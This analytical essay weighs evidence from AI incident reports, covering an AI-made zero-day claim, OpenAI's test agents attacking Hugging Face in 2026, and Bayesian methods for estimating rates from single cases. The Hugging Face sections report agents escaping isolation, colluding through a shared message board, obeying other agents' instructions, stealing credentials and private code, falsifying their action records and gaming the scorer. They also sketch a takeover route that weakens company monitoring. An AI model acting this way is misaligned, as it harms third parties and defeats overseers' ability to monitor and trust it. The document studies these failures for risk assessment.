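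Google may have stronger evidence that it hasn't published, but outsiders can't check its claim as they could with PromptLock. ESET published digital fingerprints of seven PromptLock samples, which let other researchers identify the same files. Engadget's *Google announces its first-ever discovery of a zero-day exploit made with AI* notes that Google named neither the criminals nor the company whose software they targeted. Google has good reasons to withhold these details while people are still installing a fix. But if the script had an innocent or less interesting origin, the missing details would make it much harder for anyone to come forward and say so.

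### Whether a prevented attack counts as harm

Google wrote that its discovery of the exploit "may have prevented its use". SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' errors in implementing the exploit had probably interfered with its use. The Next Web's headline said without qualification that Google had stopped the attack before it started. The article also credits Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding flaws, with discovering this one. Google praises Big Sleep in general terms in its report but doesn't say that it found this flaw.

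The reason the attack failed affects how to classify it. If Google's intervention stopped it, the attack would count as a near harm in the AI Incident Database, because the intervention was independent of the AI system. The attack probably wouldn't qualify if the exploit failed because of mistakes the AI had put in the script.

The OECD monitor, which labelled the prevented attack an incident, has a second entry for it, *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Attack Code Used by State-Backed Hackers* (2026). This entry attributes the exploit to groups backed by North Korea, China and Russia, but Google attributed it to criminals. Google discussed state-backed groups elsewhere in its report, and the automated summary seems to have merged them with the criminals. Anyone counting entries would therefore count one prevented attack twice and might record the wrong attackers.

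Like the blocked transfer at the furniture importer, the prevented attack is evidence of what criminals are trying to do, but it shouldn't count as harm in an estimate of losses. We also can't tell how much damage it would have done. The exploit bypassed only the second proof of identity, so the criminals still needed valid usernames and passwords, and Google doesn't say how many they had.

### Are there many more?

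John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told SiliconANGLE that for every zero-day exploit Google can trace to AI, "there are probably many more out there". He called the case "the tip of the iceberg" in an interview with The New York Times, which Engadget quotes. His inference holds only if investigators trace a small share of AI-made exploits. If they trace one in ten, about nine go untraced for each one traced, on average, but if they trace nine in ten, hardly any do.

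If investigators obtained half of all AI-made exploits, recognised AI in a fifth of those and published every finding, they would publicly identify 10% of AI-made exploits. These numbers are hypothetical, but the real share is probably low. Criminals try to keep zero-day exploits secret, and they can delete signs of AI use, such as comments and invented scores, in seconds. If they use AI only to find a flaw and then write the exploit themselves, the code may contain no such signs.

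Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part* accepts Google's claim but points out that Google recognised the use of AI because the script was full of obvious signs. More careful criminals wouldn't leave them. This supports Hultquist, but because the exploits Google can trace come from careless criminals, they may be a poor guide to the rest.

A low detection probability is not enough, because the traced case also has to be genuine. PromptLock shows how easily a supposed first can turn out to be something else. False alarms are common in related work. SentinelOne found MalTerminal by searching a year of VirusTotal uploads for embedded keys, the passwords programs use to access commercial AI services. According to Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4*, the search flagged more than 7,000 samples, most of them harmless programs whose developers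 had left their keys in by mistake. This search would probably also miss a program like PromptLock, which needed no commercial key because its makers ran the model on their own server.

Google could test its methods by giving analysts a mixture of exploits written by people alone, tidied up by AI, or found and written by AI, without telling them which were which. Their mistakes would show how often they miss AI use and how often they see it where there was none. Without such a test, Hultquist's "probably" is a reasonable expert judgment, but a single traced case adds little support for it.

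Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) later examined statistics on the disclosure and exploitation of flaws. It found that AI was "measurably changing" how fast people find and exploit them, and which kinds they find. These statistics are much better evidence for a claim about rates than one script is. But they don't straightforwardly confirm Hultquist's inference, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and their discoveries would increase the pace too.

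In November, Google reported that an AI framework had turned software flaws into working exploits by itself in real attacks (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). That goes further than the May case, in which nobody is known to have used the exploit successfully. But *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) explains that the framework worked from security patches, the updates that fix flaws. A software maker has to know about a flaw before it can release a patch, so these were not zero-day exploits and can't be counted among Hultquist's "many more". Organisations that haven't installed the patch yet are at risk, and a tool that writes exploits quickly would give them less time to install it.

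## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Google's claim about the AI-made exploit depends largely on one unpublished script, but this attack left far more evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face both had records of it, and outside researchers analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

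### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure its models' full hacking ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

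On 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Some then reached the internet by exploiting flaws that the store's maker didn't know about. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

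According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face first put the number of automated actions in the tens of thousands (Fortune, 2026). In a later forensic analysis, it counted roughly 17,600 over two and a half days (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

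These figures come closer to a rate than any in the fraud or espionage cases, because OpenAI knows how many agents it ran. METR gives the total only as tens of thousands, which puts the share that joined the attack between about 0.7% and 7%. Of 533 agents that had already found the others and had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined.

Neither percentage predicts what an agent would do on its own. The agents recruited and instructed one another, so the 700 attackers are closer to one incident than to 700 independent ones. Test conditions also mattered. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it ran them with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT.

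### How it came to light

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and disclosed it on 16 July. On 17 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to discover on 20 July that the agents were OpenAI's own, and the company took public responsibility on 21 July.

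METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI (2026) had first written that they broke in to obtain test solutions. METR's investigation found that the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task within hours of finding one another, or four hours according to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.

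OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI accepts most of this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as METR's report, but still lists attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR and OpenAI weigh the same transcripts differently, and some agents may well have been looking for answers while others studied the scorer.

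The evidence that the attack happened and that AI carried it out is much stronger than for GTG-1002, because Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated using their own records and agree on the main facts. The harm is also well established, though nobody has published an estimate of its cost to Hugging Face. AI's contribution is clearer than in the earlier cases, because no person was trying to hack Hugging Face and the attack would not have happened without the agents.

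### Lost control, or a test taken too far

AI safety researchers had warned for years that AI systems might act against their operators' wishes and the operators might fail to prevent it. The worry was mainly theoretical, supported by laboratory results and small episodes of cheating. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate cooperated for days and broke into Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI knowing. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case of autonomous agents planning and carrying out such an attack. OpenAI described it as a "warning shot" and wrote that agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

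The loss of control was temporary. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. The agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Once OpenAI noticed, it began stopping the test runs and locked the research model away. The attack is not an example of the scenario that worries researchers most, in which people notice and still can't stop the system.

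OpenAI at first offered a less alarming reading of the attack, writing in July that the models were "hyperfocused" and went to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, similarly told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. On this view, the attack was a large case of reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a good score. Models have done this for at least a decade, usually with harmless results.

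Several findings fit this reading. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators think that 30–40% of the tasks may be impossible by the intended route, which would have left many agents with no honest way to succeed. METR found that when agents wrote about tampering with the records of their own actions, they always aimed to fool the automated scorer, not people.

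But the agents' pursuit of their own scores doesn't explain everything they did. Some tried to help other agents by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation. A few refused, and some of those tried to stop the transfer of private data.

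The disagreement about motive affects how likely the behaviour is to recur. If impossible tasks caused it, evaluators could prevent much of it by removing those tasks or letting agents give up. If the agents had learned a general habit of helping one another and accepting one another's instructions, it could reappear in ordinary work. OpenAI's investigation partly supports both explanations. It found that unauthorised communication between agents and probing of the systems around them had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

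### What Ajeya Cotra had expected

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators, published a personal account of her mistaken assumptions before the investigation. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had created several helpers. She suspected that reports of agents leaving each other notes were garbled descriptions of something ordinary. She also thought the agents' goal had been to get the answer keys.

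She was also surprised that agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, often under pressure from others, and that they put great effort into falsifying their records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show one command while it ran another. The falsifications METR found were small and easy to spot, but more careful ones might have escaped notice.

Cotra concluded that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Some readers took this as a forecast of a takeover within six months. She explained on 30 August that she thinks that within about six months the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. It could then draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gain influence as staff delegated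 more work. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on those systems too.

This clarification answers readers who asked which weapon or invention could be ready in six months, since Cotra's scenario needs none at the start. Other objections still apply. "50% of the way" implies a scale that nobody has. The second half could also be much harder than the first, because agents would have to deceive suspicious people for months, whereas in July they spent a few days trying to deceive a scoring program. Cotra acknowledges that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. She thinks they easily could have been sneaky if they had focused on human investigators, but the transcripts can't show how well they would have done.

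The agents also got as far as they did partly because of poor containment. Readers asked why OpenAI hadn't used machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. With better isolation, the same attempts might not have led to an attack. However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security alone would prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

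Cotra's post is still useful evidence about the incident. She studies this subject professionally and had already read OpenAI's first statement, yet she badly underestimated the incident's scale. She didn't publish a probability of takeover from before and after, so the post shows which way her view moved but not how far.

### How independent the investigation was

Cotra, her METR colleague Hjalmar Wijk and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. Each return visit led to substantial revisions of the report.

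OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the behaviour in training in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to prevent a repeat, or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI added one of the seven questions they examined, on whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question is reasonable, but it is also the most likely of the seven to yield an explanation outside the model.

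OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it also commented on the tone and emphasis. METR states that, apart from deletions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It stands by its conclusions, but admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its judgments during editing.

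The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining 5% of attackers, to read most of the transcripts. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them all. But GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed lies.

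METR had called for broader access just before the investigation began. According to The Decoder, METR wants outsiders to lead or closely review investigations of serious incidents, with permission to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. In August its investigators got unusually full transcripts and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not study how training had produced the behaviour, which is probably what other developers most want to know.

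### Earlier cases that came to light later

Before the July attack on Hugging Face, AI agents had already entered at least one other outside service without permission in 2026, and OpenAI's agents had already used other people's Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI's technical report says that on 13 May an agent in training used an exposed Hugging Face password to look for a missing file. On 26 May, other agents used six exposed passwords and created a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack.

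Anthropic's models breached real systems in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At least one of these breaches therefore probably happened before the attack on Hugging Face, although it became public two weeks after that attack did.

| Event | When it happened | When it became public | How people found it |
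|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic found evidence after OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI's agents leave each other messages and reach the internet | May | August | A team at OpenAI saw some of it in late May; a later review put it together |
| OpenAI's agents take control of the software store | 26 June to 4 July | August | Alerts on 27 June and 5 July |
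| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face detected it |

By 28 July, OpenAI's review had found that agents had also used exposed passwords for four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face attack, and for a few more accounts in other evaluations. OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in as the most serious activity it had found by then.

OpenAI had noticed some of the earlier activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store, and OpenAI took it offline, fixed some of the flaws and resumed testing on 7 July. The attack began four days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance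 of the message board. The main failure in May and June was therefore a failure to recognise what the evidence meant.

Other developers' agents had misbehaved too, and some of those cases were already public. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to hide what had happened. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had contributed models and internal information to the report. Escapes had therefore been published before the attack on Hugging Face, but it was the first publicly known case in which escaped agents carried out a large break-in at another company.

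METR's August report also mentions improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, and cites an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said incidents involving the institute and the security company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

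This cluster of disclosures is weak evidence that agents suddenly became more dangerous in July, because developers had a new reason to search old records and found events from months earlier. The public still depends on companies to search their records and publish what they find. The Next Web notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model that caused most of the damage.

### What changed in testing

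For two weeks, OpenAI paused some of its training of models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run. Before July, it monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but it did not monitor the ExploitGym runs this way. It now requires monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the new controls add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training.

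Another new rule addresses the decision that went wrong in June. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rule would probably have required the person on call on 27 June to stop the run, though that depends on the severity the system assigned to the alert.

OpenAI has tested its expanded monitoring on the records from July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system would have alerted the security team around 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A good result was to be expected, because OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising exactly this behaviour.

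An incident on 20 September was a better test because nobody had prepared for it. Isolation failed again when a model in training got past a network restriction and reached the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IThome.

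Anthropic changed its tests as well. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A developer that stops testing whether its models can hack will know less about them, so halting evaluations may, for a time, reduce the risk of an accident during a test but increase the risk of releasing a model the developer doesn't understand.

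### Whether the attack caused the changes

OpenAI has given different explanations of why it introduced the new safeguards. On 18 August it told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini. Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening safeguards "in response to this incident and, separately," because of Astra, the model whose hacking ability had begun to worry it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also from 18 August, likewise lists the incident and Astra as separate developments.

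Astra could have forced a pause even without the attack, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already committed the company to halt further development of any model with Critical capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached that level, and *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. OpenAI says that Astra played no part in the attack.

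The two causes may be less separate than OpenAI suggests, because the attack may have been evidence that its models had already reached the Critical level. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several experts who thought the models behind the attack had done so. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, conceded that the framework's wording leaves room for dispute, because it requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this, and it later described Astra as the first model it had placed at the Critical level.

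OpenAI began rewarding models in training for recognising an impossible task and stopping safely, and it built exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Both measures correspond closely to what went wrong in July, so the attack probably prompted them, rather than Astra's test scores. Either the attack or Astra could explain the pause and the tighter security, though the attack probably sped them up.

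The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. In The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson denies this and says that leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now have these responsibilities. The change might bring risk assessment closer to the engineers, or it might leave nobody assessing the risks as a whole. It seems unlikely to be a response to the attack, and The Next Web links it to OpenAI's preparations to sell shares to the public.

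Anthropic's decisions are also hard to attribute. The Greek technology site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said it had decided this independently of any security incidents.

### New rules since October

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new Preparedness Framework it was writing in August. Its *Safety* page lists nine posts between 7 October and 9 November, and none of them is a revised framework. One introduces Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. IThome reports that Control Room can stop a research model from producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The system runs on the infrastructure that operates the models, so OpenAI doesn't have to rely on each research project to build its own shutdown mechanism.

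On 29 October OpenAI also updated its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the new version is founded on faithfulness to human intent, so models should work out what people want and not simply follow instructions literally. This is relevant to agents that kept working on a test long after they had gone outside its terms. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

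OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. According to IThome's summary, OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it can't rely on isolation alone to contain capable models. It will train its most advanced models without access to the live internet and will use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed. OpenAI expects these cases to slow its releases.

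OpenAI went further on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared standards for all developers. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed each of a series of capability thresholds, the first of which would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures, but outsiders can't verify them because the company calculated them with internal code.

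## How far one case should move a probability estimate

The attack on Hugging Face proved that AI agents can escape from a test and break into another company without being told to. One verified case is enough to prove that a harm can happen (an existence claim), but it is weak evidence of how often that harm will happen (a rate claim).

A single case can therefore prove that a type of harm exists, but it proves almost nothing about how often that harm occurs. Doctors have also debated what an anecdote can prove about the side effects of drugs, many of which they first report as single cases. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that some of these reports need no further verification. If a laboratory finds that a patient's urinary stone consists almost entirely of the drug triamterene, the drug must have caused the stone or at least contributed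 heavily to it. If the stone contains only a little triamterene, the drug may have settled on an existing stone. Even for the clearest side effects, researchers would need separate data to quantify the risk.

The records in the Hugging Face case contain the agents' own commands, so they link the agents to the harm as directly as a kidney stone made of triamterene links the drug to the stone. The evidence from the 2019 voice call is weaker, more like a patient feeling ill the day after taking a pill. The pill could be responsible, but so could many other things.

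Weak cases can still be useful. Loke and colleagues judged case reports of side effects by whether anyone later validated them formally or added them to the product information, and concluded that their value was limited. A letter in reply, *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions do what they are supposed to do*, argues that case reports are meant to generate signals, which are reasons to investigate. By that standard, the report of the 2019 call was useful if it prompted insurers to look for cloned voices, even if the caller was a human mimic.

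### Updating on a report

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence justifies. It is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after seeing the evidence. A probability of 30% is the same as odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43.

Outsiders usually learn of a case from a report, which can be mistaken. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that criminals in her country use cloned voices for payment fraud. If they do, she puts the chance that a newspaper will report a case this year at 60%. If they don't, she puts it at 10%, because a reporter might mistake a good human mimic for software. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 10, or 6. If a newspaper does report a case, her odds rise from 0.43 to 2.57, which is a probability of 72%.

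If newspapers blame AI for almost any convincing phone call, so that the chance of a mistaken story is 40%, the ratio falls to 1.5 and her probability rises only to 39%.

An analyst who saw a criminal clone a voice would be certain that criminals in that country clone voices. A news report can't make her certain unless mistaken reports are impossible, so treating it as a direct observation overstates the evidence. If a mistaken story has a 10% chance of appearing in a country where no criminals clone voices, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10, even if newspapers report every genuine case.

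### What determines the likelihood ratio

How far one case should move an estimate usually depends most on the chance that it is a false alarm. The mistake over PromptLock is a reason to assume that chance is fairly high for claims about malicious code. It should be lower when investigators have logs from the AI system, although logs don't help much with claims about what AI contributed.

Independent checks can increase the ratio quickly. If a second report also has a ratio of 6 and its author could not have made the same mistake as the first, the combined ratio is 36, which raises the evaluator's estimate from 30% to 94%. A newspaper article that repeats the first report without checking it has a ratio of about 1, so it barely changes the estimate. Most articles about GTG-1002 repeat the original report in this way, whereas Hugging Face and OpenAI kept separate records of the July attack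 that support each other.

The reporter's interests are harder to judge. A report's weight depends on the ratio between the share of genuine cases the reporter publishes and the share of mistaken ones. Eagerness to publish doesn't change this ratio by itself, but interests that make a company accept weak evidence lower it. Suppose two security firms have each found an apparent first case. One publishes 90% of genuine cases and 60% of mistaken ones, a ratio of 1.5. The other publishes 30% and 5%, a ratio of 6. A third firm that published 60% and 10% would also have a ratio of 6, despite publishing twice as often as the second.

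When a company admits something that damages it, the admission usually has a high likelihood ratio, meaning the company is much more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. OpenAI had little to gain from falsely claiming that its own agents had attacked another company. It had more reason to shape its explanation of why they attacked, so the explanation deserves less weight than the admission.

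One report can have very different likelihood ratios for different claims. The Arup case is good evidence that criminals use deepfakes to steal from companies. But its ratio is close to 1 for the claim that they could fake several people live, because police believed the video was prerecorded.

### Expected and surprising reports

An evaluator who already expected a harm should change her estimate very little when somebody reports it. The table shows how the same illustrative ratios affect three priors.

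| Prior | After a report with a ratio of 1.5 | After a report with a ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 24% |
| 30% | 39% | 72% |
| 95% | 97% | 99% |

A person who starts at 95% can rise by at most five percentage points. She may react calmly to a dramatic case because she already took the risk seriously, rather than because she is complacent. A person who starts at exactly zero doesn't move at all, however large the likelihood ratio, which is a good reason to avoid a prior of zero for anything that isn't logically impossible.

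If a story would raise the evaluator's estimate, the absence of one must lower it. In the first newspaper example, a year without a story has a likelihood ratio of 40% to 90%, or 0.44, which would lower her estimate from 30% to 16%. She sees a 25% chance of a story, which would raise her estimate to 72%, so her average estimate a year from now is a quarter of 72% plus three-quarters of 16%, which equals her current 30%. An evaluator is therefore making a mistake if she plans to become more worried after an incident but to stay just as worried without one.

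A forecast written down beforehand is much better evidence of what someone expected than a claim made afterwards, especially if it covers each part of the event separately. Ajeya Cotra, the METR investigator, had expected a few escaped agents but not large-scale cooperation. Confirmation that agents had escaped should therefore have barely changed her estimates, while learning how many had worked together should have changed them a lot.

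### From one case to a rate

An evaluator who is certain that one case is genuine still needs a model to estimate a rate from it. A common choice is a Poisson process, in which cases occur independently at a steady rate of *λ* per year. The evaluator doesn't know *λ*, so she describes her uncertainty with a Gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers with two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/*b*. Gamma(*a*, *b*) carries roughly as much information as having seen *a* cases in *b* years of perfect observation.

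The update after k documented cases in T years takes three steps:

1. The prior density for λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ).
2. If people document each case with probability d, they should document dλT cases on average. The probability that they document exactly k is proportional to λ^k × e^(−dTλ).
3. Multiplying the two gives λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+dT)λ), which is the shape of Gamma(a+k, b+dT). The mean of that distribution is (a+k)/(b+dT).

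The estimate is a/(b+dT) with no documented cases and (a+1)/(b+dT) with one. The estimate with one case is therefore (a+1)/a times the estimate with none, which is three times as high when a is 0.5 but only a fifth higher when a is 5. Both priors in the next table have a mean of 0.5 cases a year, but the evaluator with Gamma(5, 10) is much more confident in that mean. The observation period is two years, and all the numbers are illustrative.

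| Prior | Detection probability | Cases per year if nobody documents one | Cases per year after one documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Gamma(0.5, 1) | 0.1 | 0.42 | 1.25 |
| Gamma(5, 10) | 1 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Gamma(5, 10) | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

With perfect detection, the first evaluator's estimate stays at 0.5 cases a year, because she expected one case in two years and saw one. The case still matters, because two years without one would have cut her estimate to 0.17.

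With a detection probability of 0.1, her estimate rises to 1.25 a year. She had expected about one documented case in 20 years, so a case within two years is a surprise. A cruder calculation would count one documented case as ten real ones in two years, or 5 a year. The model gives a much lower figure because two years at 10% detection provide only as much information as about ten weeks of perfect observation, and the prior counts as a full year of it.

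Drug safety offers some precedent for a detection probability that low. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends repeating calculations with the observed cases multiplied by up to 10, to allow for under-reporting. These multipliers are assumptions to test, and they do not show that AI incidents have a similar detection probability.

The averages in the table also leave out a lot of uncertainty. After one case with perfect detection, the first evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between about one case in 17 years and 1.3 cases a year (her 90% credible interval). *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* reports similar uncertainty in a ranking of security risks for language models. Some intervals for a risk's position run from 6th to 20th, and the final ranking gives incident data only a quarter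 of the weight.

Another useful number is the chance of at least one case in the next year. For a known rate, it is 1 − e^(−rate), the formula that *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) proposes for security incidents at a company. That would give 39% for a rate of 0.5 and 71% for a rate of 1.25. Averaging over the first evaluator's uncertainty about the rate lowers these chances to 35% and 60%. Even when the chance of a case is 60%, the chance that anyone documents one is only 11% if the detection probability stays at 0.1.

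All of this assumes that the one case is genuine and relevant. If the evaluator thinks there is a 72% chance that it is genuine, she can roughly adjust for this by averaging the estimates for one case and for none, weighted by that chance. With perfect detection, this gives 0.41 a year instead of 0.50. On relevance, *RiskLens* (2026) concludes that people still have to judge whether the conditions of a past incident apply to a new product. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face with their filters against hacking turned off, so the case should count for less in an estimate about the public ChatGPT.

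### Where the prior comes from

The value of a strongly affects the result, so an evaluator has to justify it. One option is to build a prior from the steps of an attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines estimates for individual steps into an annual probability of at least one successful incident. It also compares estimates from human experts with those from a language model. The language model's estimates were substantially more pessimistic about how much an AI system with top marks on one hacking benchmark would help an attacker.

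Nuclear engineers have used this approach for decades. According to *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016), their models imply one major accident every 2,500 years for a world with 400 reactors, while past events imply one every 25 years.

Suppose a regulator gives the historical rate a 10% chance of being right and the engineering rate 90%, and then exactly one further accident happens in 25 years. That outcome has a probability of about 37% under the historical rate and 1% under the engineering rate. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 37, which raises the regulator's probability for the historical rate from 10% to about 80%. One case can change a rate estimate a great deal when it is very unlikely under one of two competing models and much more likely under the other. The regulator must use a new accident because the historical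 rate already includes the old ones.

Evaluators who lack such models often choose a prior meant to contain almost no information. Kerman, in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, warns that the conventional choices can be surprisingly influential when events are rare, and proposes Gamma(1/3, 0) instead. After two years with perfect detection and no cases, Kerman's prior gives an estimate of 0.17 cases a year, while Gamma(1, 0), another standard choice, gives 0.5. With one case in the same two years, the estimates are 0.67 and 1. The first case is therefore also useful because it reduces the disagreement between the priors from a factor of three to a factor of 1.5.

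### When nobody has reported a case

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk of a harm with no documented cases. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report a series of operations without a serious complication. If n patients had no complication, the surgeon can be 95% confident that the risk is at most about 3/n.

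If the risk of a complication in each operation is p, the chance of n operations in a row without one is (1−p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the rule's upper limit, which is approximately 3/n for n above 30 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. When Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole surgery with no major injuries to blood vessels, the upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations.

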